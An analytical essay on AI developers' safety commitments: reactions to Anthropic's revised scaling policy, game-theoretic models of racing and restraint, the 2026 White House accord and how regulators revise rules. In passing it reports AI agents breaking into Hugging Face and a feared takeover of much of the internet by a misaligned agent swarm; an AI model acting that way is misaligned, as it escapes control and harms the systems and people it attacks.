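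An AI company that drops a pause commitment and carries on is more like the president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. If the analogy holds, the company will face a smaller penalty than it would for an empty threat, but saying "we learned something new" won't reduce that penalty as much. Levy and colleagues also found that worries about whether anyone would believe future US promises explained much of the penalty for both kinds of reversal. Doubts about the president's competence had a smaller and less consistent effect.

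*Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), a later experiment, found the penalty again when it named the president as Donald Trump or Barack Obama. Either president could reduce it by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this from him. No one could check that reason, so these respondents were more forgiving than the observer in the worked example should be. A company could exploit this by offering a reason that sounds responsible but can't be tested.

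### How far these results apply to AI companies

The experiments are good evidence that many people dislike inconsistency in itself, but poor evidence of how large the penalty would be for an AI company. The respondents read a short story about an imaginary crisis and answered straight away, whereas people who follow AI policy have years of history with each company and can argue with its staff. Voters can also remove a president, while most people who distrust an AI company can only stop buying from it or refuse to work there.

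The effect may not even matter much in real foreign policy. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard examined historical crises and said that supporters of the theory had offered very little evidence beyond simulations. They found that the public's concern for the country's reputation was largely the same whether or not a leader had made an explicit threat. In the fairly rare cases where leaders did lose support, the public had usually favoured a hard line already and had pushed the leader to make the threat.

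Something similar seems to have happened with the RSP. Many of the angriest reactions came from people who already thought AI companies should slow down. They might have been nearly as angry at Anthropic for racing ahead if it had never promised anything, so it's hard to tell how much of the anger was about the broken promise.

A penalty also has to be large enough to change what a company does. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) points out that Tomz showed that audience costs exist without comparing them with the political cost of going to war. An AI company would compare the damage to its reputation with what it would lose by pausing. If a long pause would lose it billions of dollars and perhaps its lead, a few weeks of bad press are unlikely to make it keep its word.

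### How well companies kept their White House promises

An observer should base their starting belief about a company on its record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the promises made by seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The paper splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point for each action that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had taken.

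The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only about five months earlier. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

Companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. The three questions on this covered cybersecurity practices, programmes for detecting insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. Across 16 companies, that average amounts to about 8 of a possible 48 points. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points.

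These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise and published nothing. Companies have a reason to be discreet about security. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they never agreed to publish evidence. Some of the companies mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues accept most of this, but argue that companies could probably reveal more without harming their security or their business.

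About a year and a half after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm that AI companies had kept about half of their promises, but could not tell whether they had kept the rest. That uncertainty matters for trust, because a promise that nobody can check does little to distinguish a company that is bound by its promises from one that isn't. Even a confirmed promise may reveal little if the company would have done the same anyway. A company that sells AI to businesses, for example, would presumably protect its models and report their limitations even without a White House commitment.

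Promises are more revealing once keeping them requires a sacrifice. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, said that AI companies had broken every such promise he could recall as soon as it required one. His one exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to an ethics board. Yudkowsky says that Google then broke that agreement. After he wrote this, OpenAI did keep such a promise. In August 2026 it held back Astra, as its Preparedness Framework required, though the delay lasted only weeks.

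### How people reacted to version 3.0

The reactions to version 3.0 fit the worked example fairly well. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, mainly because they thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and decided that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so the revision couldn't reduce their trust in that promise by much.

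A commenter on Mowshowitz's post, who had believed in the commitment, reacted very differently. The commenter had "given up entirely" on taking Anthropic's public statements at face value and had also lost confidence in their own ability to tell whom to trust. Yudkowsky said he had never believed the policy, so he had no belief in it to revise.

Williams and Freund changed their minds mostly about whether the new policy was sensible, and were more cautious about whether anyone should believe it. They understood why people might doubt Anthropic's new commitments, and wrote that whether it could rebuild trust would depend on whether it followed through. So a reader can agree with them that version 3.0 was reasonable and still put less weight on its promises.

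Mowshowitz went further, writing, "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He asked Anthropic's staff to stop using the word "committed" unless they meant it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had just said Anthropic was committed to doing at least as well as its competitors if they were all openly doing the right thing. Habryka thought the company had disowned the idea of a commitment so thoroughly that nobody could now accuse it of breaking one. Drake Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but Mowshowitz preferred "intending".

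Thomas made a more useful distinction in Anthropic's defence. He believes the company follows its current policy, and that people should criticise it loudly if it doesn't. He thinks its record is bad on things people thought it had promised for ever. If he is right, an outsider can reasonably believe Anthropic's description of its current safeguards, while giving much less weight to what it says about safeguards for models it has yet to build.

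Mowshowitz probably overstates the case in saying that no commitments are left. Anthropic still publishes goals with dates, and people can see whether it meets them. For instance, it finished its automated search for jailbreaks almost three months before the deadline. But he is right about promises that require sacrifice. After February, outsiders had little reason to expect Anthropic to keep such a promise just because it had written it down.

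### The delay of November 2026

Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead with almost any risk whenever stopping was expensive. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

Anthropic announced a six-week delay at the end of November. It's hard to say how costly the delay was, and Amodei and Lifland disagreed about how much it mattered. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently weren't alarmed, though rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, which might also have moved the price.

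Anthropic's staffing changes are better evidence that it gave something up. Nolan writes that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company that wanted only good publicity could have given up less.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay saw the staff moves as a sign that the company was serious. Another asked whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of their training. A third replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. The first commenter also thought OpenAI had slowed by about as much that autumn because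 of its own safety problems. If so, the delay hurt Anthropic's competitive position less than stopping alone would have, and it is a weaker test of Mowshowitz's prediction about what Anthropic would do when its rivals kept going.

Amodei had written that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances force it to. The next day, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed Anthropic's unilateral steps among the week's news.

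A six-week delay is a borderline case at best under the test he set in April. It would come closer to meeting that test if Anthropic extended the delay, which it says it may do if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It would come closer still if competitors were training larger models in the meantime.

### Whether good conduct can rebuild trust in promises

*Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports a laboratory game in which people decided over several rounds whether to pass money to a partner, who could share the proceeds or keep them. If the partner behaved selfishly at first and then consistently acted well, trust recovered. If the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same run of good behaviour. A promise to change made trust recover faster, but it helped less after a deception.

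An AI company can take some encouragement from this, if people believe it changed its mind rather than misled them. Anthropic will find it harder to convince people of that if its staff had answered their questions too confidently. Unannounced changes are also risky, because someone who discovers one later may feel deceived as well as let down. But the players in the game saw every move within minutes and faced the same choice each time. Outsiders see only part of what an AI company does, and its everyday choices are much easier than a decision to stop for a year.

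Running the earlier calculation in the other direction shows why this matters. Suppose the observer's belief has fallen to 13 percent, and that a bound company keeps an easy promise 95 percent of the time and a loose one 85 percent. One kept promise raises the belief only to 14 percent. If the promise is hard to keep, so that a bound company keeps it 90 percent of the time and a loose one 20 percent, the belief rises to 40 percent. A company would have to keep 13 or 14 easy promises to gain as much. These numbers are invented too, but they suggest why a long list of met goals may not impress critics much.

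Anthropic had not promised to delay its next model, so the delay is evidence about its values and judgement but only weak evidence about whether it keeps its promises. That may be enough for some purposes. Mowshowitz has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that says it will take a stand later, and he gives Anthropic credit for standing up for its beliefs in its dispute with the US Department of War. People who trust a company to choose well need its promises less. But they can't plan around choices it hasn't made yet, and they have to hope that its leaders and their views don't change.

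Anthropic has also begun to make new promises and keep them. Amodei says that the company committed in the autumn to bringing in outside evaluators with access like that of employees, and has since begun working with some. He also hopes to formalise its other voluntary steps over time. This is a sensible way to rebuild trust, because people can see both the promise and the result. But letting evaluators in is much easier than stopping, so it is closer to the promises in the calculation that are easy to keep.

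Another commenter on the delay didn't expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. He made an exception for the last few months before superintelligent AI, when the gain could be enormous. Years of good behaviour at lower stakes are only weak evidence of what a company would do then.

Anthropic could still make the current delay more informative by publishing the security and alignment standard it wants to reach by January, then waiting until it meets that standard, even if this takes until spring. It would then have kept a difficult promise.

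## What a revision does to cooperation between rivals

Other AI developers read a company's safety commitments too, and may base their own level of caution on how careful they expect that company to be. Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was about these rivals. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when one company's promise will influence its rivals.

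### When a promise can change what a rival does

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model they can't yet make safe. Each can either hold its model back or race ahead. The tables below use invented numbers to show how much each developer likes each result. Higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
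| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose rivals A and B face the same payoffs. If A holds back, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If A races, B gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. B therefore races whatever A does, and A reasons the same way, though both would do better if both held back. A firm promise from A to hold back doesn't help, because B still races if it believes the promise, and A gets 0. If A then drops the promise and races, A gets 2 instead of 0, and B gets 2 instead of 4.

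| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here the 3s and 4s have changed places, perhaps because both developers are frightened enough of the technology to prefer joint restraint to winning. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. B should now hold back if it is confident enough that A will. If *q* is the chance that A holds back, B can expect:

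holding back: 4*q*

racing: 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

B does better by holding back than by racing when *q*, its confidence that A will keep its promise, is above two-thirds. At 80 percent confidence, holding back is worth 3.2 to B and racing is worth 2.8. If A rewrites the promise and B's confidence falls to 50 percent, holding back is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. B then races, and A races too once it sees this, although neither company's goals have changed.

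Real developers have several rivals, and if one of them races, that may be enough to end everyone else's restraint. If B is 90 percent sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and they decide independently, it is only 59 percent sure that all five will (0.9<sup>5</sup>), which is too low for B to hold back itself. Restraint therefore requires very reliable promises from nearly every company, and a single company can undo it by weakening its own promise.

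An openly conditional promise can work even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A promises to hold back as long as B does, and to race as soon as B races. If B believes this, it can no longer expect to get 4 and must choose between joint restraint, worth 3, and a joint race, worth 2. But A must be able to see what B is doing, and the promise fails if B can build a lasting lead before A notices.

Karnofsky thinks the real situation is harder than this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says it doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a lone pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". He doesn't name them, and says this could change. We could model such a company as valuing joint restraint at only 1, since stopping now would leave it permanently behind. It would then prefer a joint race, and only a law or a change in what it wants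 would get it to stop, not a promise from A, conditional or unconditional.

These are the developers' own preferences, and the public's may be different. If the world is safer with one company racing than with two, A's restraint is worth having even if B keeps racing. Anthropic's case for version 3.0 depends on the claim that such one-sided restraint is not worth having.

### The case against pausing alone

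Anthropic claims that when a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Karnofsky thought a lone pause in early 2026 would look like crying wolf, and he expected it to help Anthropic's rivals raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky also argues that a company in the lead is "the most credible party to offer or advocate a draw". Rivals are more likely to accept a pause enforced by law if they don't expect to win without one, so a company that stopped first would weaken its bargaining position. He accepts that a company could still be right to pause alone in some circumstances. He has a private document about those circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone could write them into a commitment.

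Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal that could have prompted action to solve it. Later events slightly support Karnofsky's view. In September 2026, when Anthropic was at the frontier, Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). But that summer's security incidents had alarmed the whole industry, so we can't tell how much Anthropic's position contributed to their support.

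The argument is also much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model without safeguards that helps people make weapons, attackers can use that model, and a second developer's filters won't prevent much harm. But if the danger is that companies lose control of their own models, each company in the race adds a separate chance of disaster.

Suppose five developers each run a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6 percent. If one stopped, the total would fall only to 7.8 percent, so each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution is small.

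### How developers have written competition into their promises

Anthropic and OpenAI have both put terms about competitors in their frameworks. The terms differ in how easily a company can use them and what it has to admit when it does.

| Clause | Trigger | Effect | What the company must disclose | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 (September 2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness is likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, where AI would help in the defence | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions substantially | Its case for doing so, as far as possible | Anthropic, in consultation with governments |
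| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 (October 2024) | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | The overall level of risk, including from its own models; it must also press the US government to regulate | The clause names nobody |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk and they stay stronger than the other developer's | That it has made the change, with information to support the claim that it is still the more careful | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
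| Anthropic, RSP 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its competitors at the same level can show that their risks are contained | Anthropic must delay if its own safeguards fall short | How it compares with competitors, if it uses them to help justify going ahead at a high level of risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust too if the comparison plays a major role |

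Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed it to act on a forecast that another developer was about to cross a threshold, whereas OpenAI requires confirmation that the other developer's system already exists.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay ahead of the other developer on safety is the best idea in the table. Suppose company X lowers its safeguards because Y's are weak, but keeps them stronger than Y's. Y can't then use the same kind of clause to lower its own, because X's are still stronger. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such condition, so two companies with that clause could have taken turns citing each other to lower their safeguards.

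Williams and Freund point out that Version 3.0 reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match it, whereas now it starts from a lower level and adds stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the old rule would have kept the stronger safeguards in place and the new one never makes them binding. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met.

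Both cases will probably be rare. Amodei says the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so it is hard to have clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon. The other case doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. A critic in the comments on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic now promises only to be as safe as the least safe company. That is a fair description of the promise to delay, but it overlooks the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic keeps whatever others do.

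Karnofsky describes these terms as a way to signal intentions, and thinks that solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He was reluctant to promise that Anthropic would pause whenever it lacked evidence about competitors, because the company might then have to do something very costly that nobody thought was a good idea.

A third promise in the same appendix may do more good. If a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model. A developer considering a new safeguard usually has to worry about bearing the cost alone. This promise gives it some reason to expect that at least one rival will follow. Williams and Freund want other companies to copy the promise.

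### What happens if everyone argues this way

The most obvious objection to the argument from competition is that every developer can use it, and each one that relaxes its commitments gives the rest a better excuse to do the same. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and in March 2026 Williams and Freund worried that some would cite its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

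Karnofsky answers that the promises were never going to hold. He didn't believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy, so he saw little to lose in admitting it. He thought that if companies kept the promises until they became painful and then abandoned them all at once, the whole idea of safety frameworks might be abandoned with them. He would rather companies competed on the quality of their Risk Reports and safety roadmaps, which outsiders can compare, than on how strict their policies sound.

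Critics also say that Anthropic helps create the political climate it complains about. One commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that he never mentioned the company's part in this. Another said that Amodei often opens essays by disparaging the possibility of a pause, and that frontier developers have a responsibility to create political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. A defender replied that Anthropic supports regulation, funds political campaigns for it, and has opposed attempts to stop states from passing AI laws. A third commenter answered that the campaign material also includes messages about keeping America ahead in the AI race, which do little to end the race.

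This objection has some force, because a company with Anthropic's money and access to politicians can influence the political climate. Williams and Freund make a milder version of the point, that a company which thinks only regulation can solve the problem should push harder for it than Anthropic was. Version 3.0 partly addresses this. If Anthropic relies on competitors to help justify going ahead at a high level of risk, it must describe in its Risk Report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Readers can then judge whether it tried to change the conditions it cites as an excuse.

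The best reply to the critics is that an openly conditional promise is more honest than an absolute one that Anthropic would abandon under pressure, and gives rivals a reason to match it. Williams and Freund accept the point about honesty and add that keeping the old promise, with its escape clause, would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot.

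The point about matching is right in theory, as the prisoner's dilemma shows, but a rival has to know what will satisfy the condition. Jared Kaplan's offer to match competitors who were all openly doing the right thing leaves Anthropic to decide what the right thing is and whether they are doing it, so a competitor that wanted to take up the offer would have trouble knowing when it had done enough.

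### What other developers did after February 2026

Several developers revised their frameworks around the same time or soon afterwards. Microsoft loosened at least one commitment in February, as did xAI in June. Meta added dozens of new commitments in April, and Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework that month.

None of them appears to have cited Anthropic as a reason. That doesn't prove much, because a company that loosened its commitments because Anthropic did would have little reason to say so. But the timing makes it hard to blame version 3.0, since developers were already loosening their commitments. Microsoft had probably drafted its revision before it saw Anthropic's. DeepMind had already made one of its thresholds vaguer in 2025, and OpenAI added its clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite.

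OpenAI's conduct in August is the best evidence against a general collapse. It held back Astra because its framework required it to, and it didn't use its clause about competitors. Six months earlier, Anthropic had argued that a company stopping alone could make the world less safe. But the delay was short, and OpenAI might have behaved differently if a rival had been about to release something similar.

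Anthropic's revision probably didn't turn a stag hunt into a race in 2026, because there is little sign that any rival was holding back in the expectation that Anthropic would do the same. The revision may have done harm that is harder to see. By the autumn, several companies said they wanted to slow down together, and a leading developer's established promise to pause would have been a useful starting point.

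### Attempts at joint restraint

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. These tools would provide a way to slow down together, which nobody has yet. The employees did not ask for an immediate pause.

In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet if it was as badly misaligned. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about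 these dangers, but that an extra year or two would now be very valuable.

He proposed three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

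This order makes sense because letting evaluators in is much less of a burden on a company than stopping, so a company can do it before its rivals do, and because a conditional promise is useless until rivals can see whether the others are keeping theirs. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination in the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, and an agreement to release models more slowly could look much like such an agreement.

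The third step matters because American companies that slowed down together would be in the same position towards China as one company that slowed down by itself would be towards its rivals. In November's short *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), governments agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

Joint restraint could also make some safeguards cheaper. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their most capable models against the strongest attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, so companies inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat one another as likely to steal their models.

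### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page, deliberately light agreement that Trump called "morally binding".

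The signatories agreed to four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

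The accord is voluntary. Press accounts quote no terms on withdrawal, such as a notice period or a duty to explain, no penalty for breaking the accord, and nothing that would require a company to slow down. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies already followed several of the practices, though their controls didn't always work. Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as more complete, saying the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

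The accord is limited as a step towards joint restraint because the auditors report to each company's own board, and none of the published terms gives rivals a right to see the results. Google's board may learn that Google's controls work, but that doesn't help Anthropic judge whether it can safely hold back. The regular meetings could partly solve this if the companies use them to compare evidence as well as to discuss best practice.

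A government that tests every company's models could help rivals know whether the others are keeping their commitments. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In August the leading companies and the White House also agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government hasn't published the rules, which has annoyed smaller developers. A company that can't read the rules can't tell what its competitors have agreed to or whether they have done it.

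In his November essay, Amodei moved from voluntary steps towards legislation. He proposed required risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can build better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Unlike a promise, a law like this would change the payoffs for a company that sees others' restraint as an opportunity.

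Amodei still thinks companies can influence one another without a law. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is believable for practices that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk assessment, but a company would have to lose a great many recruits before it accepted a three-month delay in a race with its rivals.

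## How regulators revise rules that people have planned around

A law can bind every developer at once, which no company's promise can do. But governments also reverse their rules, and a company may spend heavily on preparing for a rule that is then withdrawn. American courts have decided what a government agency owes people when it changes its position. Their answer suits AI companies better in one respect than the tests for overruling a precedent, because an agency, like a company, writes its own rules and can reopen them without waiting for anyone to sue.

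### What American agencies have to explain

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation told carmakers to start fitting airbags or automatic seat belts from the 1982 model year. In 1981, under a new president, the department's road safety agency withdrew the requirement. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts, so the agency no longer expected the rule to do much good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that withdrawing a rule takes the same kind of reasoned explanation as making one. The agency had explained what was wrong with the belts, but it hadn't considered requiring airbags instead. Four justices added, in a partial dissent, that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one. The ruling led the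 department to bring the requirement back in a modified form the following year.

The next case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox* (2009), was about swearing on television. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had long let a single swear word in a live programme pass. It dropped that policy in 2004 and later found that Fox had broken the rules at two awards shows broadcast before the change. A lower court wanted a more substantial explanation because the commission had changed course, but the Supreme Court disagreed. An agency ordinarily has to show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It has to explain more fully if the new policy contradicts the factual findings behind the old one, or if people have seriously relied on the old one. Justice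 Breyer argued in dissent that an agency should also have to explain why it changed its mind. In 2012 the Court threw out the findings against the broadcasters anyway, because they had no fair warning of the new policy when the shows went out.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the point about reliance in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). Since 1978 the Department of Labor had treated service advisers at car dealerships, who sell repairs to customers, as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had designed their pay plans around the exemption. In 2011 the department reversed its position with almost no explanation, so the Court refused to give the new regulation the usual deference. In 2018 the Court interpreted the statute itself and decided that the advisers were exempt. The department's rule might have survived if the department had explained the change better in 2011.

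Far more people stood to lose in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). About 700,000 people who had arrived in the country illegally as children had received renewable two-year protection from deportation, which also made them eligible for work permits and some benefits. In 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security ended the programme because the attorney general had concluded that it was unlawful. But the attorney general's legal objection was to the benefits. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* explains that the secretary had to consider keeping the protection without the benefits, and whether anyone had legitimately relied on the programme, though not every alternative.

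The government argued that nobody could rely on a programme that lasted two years at a time and expressly gave no legal rights. Chief Justice Roberts replied that these facts might make the reliance count for less, but that the department had to weigh it before deciding. He also refused to consider new reasons that the next secretary offered nine months later. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's warning that the RSP would evolve might make reliance on the policy count for less, but Anthropic would still have to weigh that reliance before revising it. Karnofsky's explanation of the narrower insider standard, which also came nine months late, could be disregarded.

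The most recent case limits the claims people can make against a regulator. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told companies what evidence to submit if they wanted to sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes, and then rejected their applications. An appeals court accused it of a "regulatory switcheroo", but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling (Howe, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). According to Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, a court should first ask whether the agency changed its position, and only then whether it gave a satisfactory reason. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes Justice Alito's opinion that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest". An AI developer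 that plans around lenient enforcement therefore has no complaint if the regulator turns out to be strict.

Under these cases, an agency that changes a rule must admit the change, give good reasons for it, explain more fully if it is contradicting its own earlier findings, and weigh serious reliance on the old rule. It can still make a bad change if it explains itself well.

### Legislatures, presidents and the European Union

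American legislatures don't have to give this kind of explanation. When someone challenges an ordinary economic law, the court asks whether lawmakers could have had a rational reason for it, and doesn't need to determine their actual reason. The Constitution limits some retroactive laws and some interference with existing contracts, but a legislature can usually repeal a rule that hasn't taken effect yet for any reason. A president can revoke an executive order just as freely, because the statute applied in the agency cases doesn't cover the president.

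The European Union's treaties require legal acts to state their reasons, which is why EU regulations begin with pages of numbered explanations called recitals. EU courts also protect "legitimate expectations", so an EU institution that has given someone precise, unconditional and consistent assurances can't simply disregard them.

In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted a European payment to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, he couldn't get a production quota, because quotas depended on sales in a year when he had sold none. The European Court of Justice held that the authorities could not encourage him to stop and then penalise him for stopping, and it later held them liable for losses of this kind.

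The principle seldom blocks a change. The courts expect a careful business to know that authorities may use their discretion, so they mostly protect people from sudden changes and from traps like Mulder's, often through a transition period or compensation. An American agency can generally satisfy the courts with a good explanation, while an EU institution may also have to ease the change for the people affected.

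### The EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The duties for the first group should have applied from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. The main dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are these:

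| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

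Lawmakers justified the change by saying that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, because the technical standards that explain in detail how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. They did not argue that high-risk AI had turned out to be safer than they thought. Their argument was about workability, and it's a fairly good one, since a company can't easily meet a standard that doesn't exist.

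However, officials had caused much of the problem. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the European Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, its second missed deadline, and that several countries had yet to name an enforcement body. Under treaty law, a state can't escape its obligations by citing a change it caused by breaking them. The excuse is better here because companies would have suffered from the officials' lateness. But job applicants weren't at fault either, and they have to wait 16 months longer for protection.

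According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first proposed that the duties apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and no later than the dates in the table. The final law has only the fixed dates. The conditional version might have protected people sooner, but companies would have had to plan around an announcement that could come at any time from the Commission, which kept missing its deadlines. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same pressure to postpone.

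Companies that had already paid to comply got nothing back, while rivals that had waited saved money. The transition terms also favour companies that had not prepared. A high-risk system that is on the market before its new compliance date is exempt from the duties until its maker significantly changes its design, and the European Union clarified that this covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company could therefore start selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. Under the old timetable, it would have had to start before August 2026 to get the same exemption. So the postponement permanently exempts some systems and delays the rules for others, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The exemption may be small in practice, because few AI products keep the same design for long.

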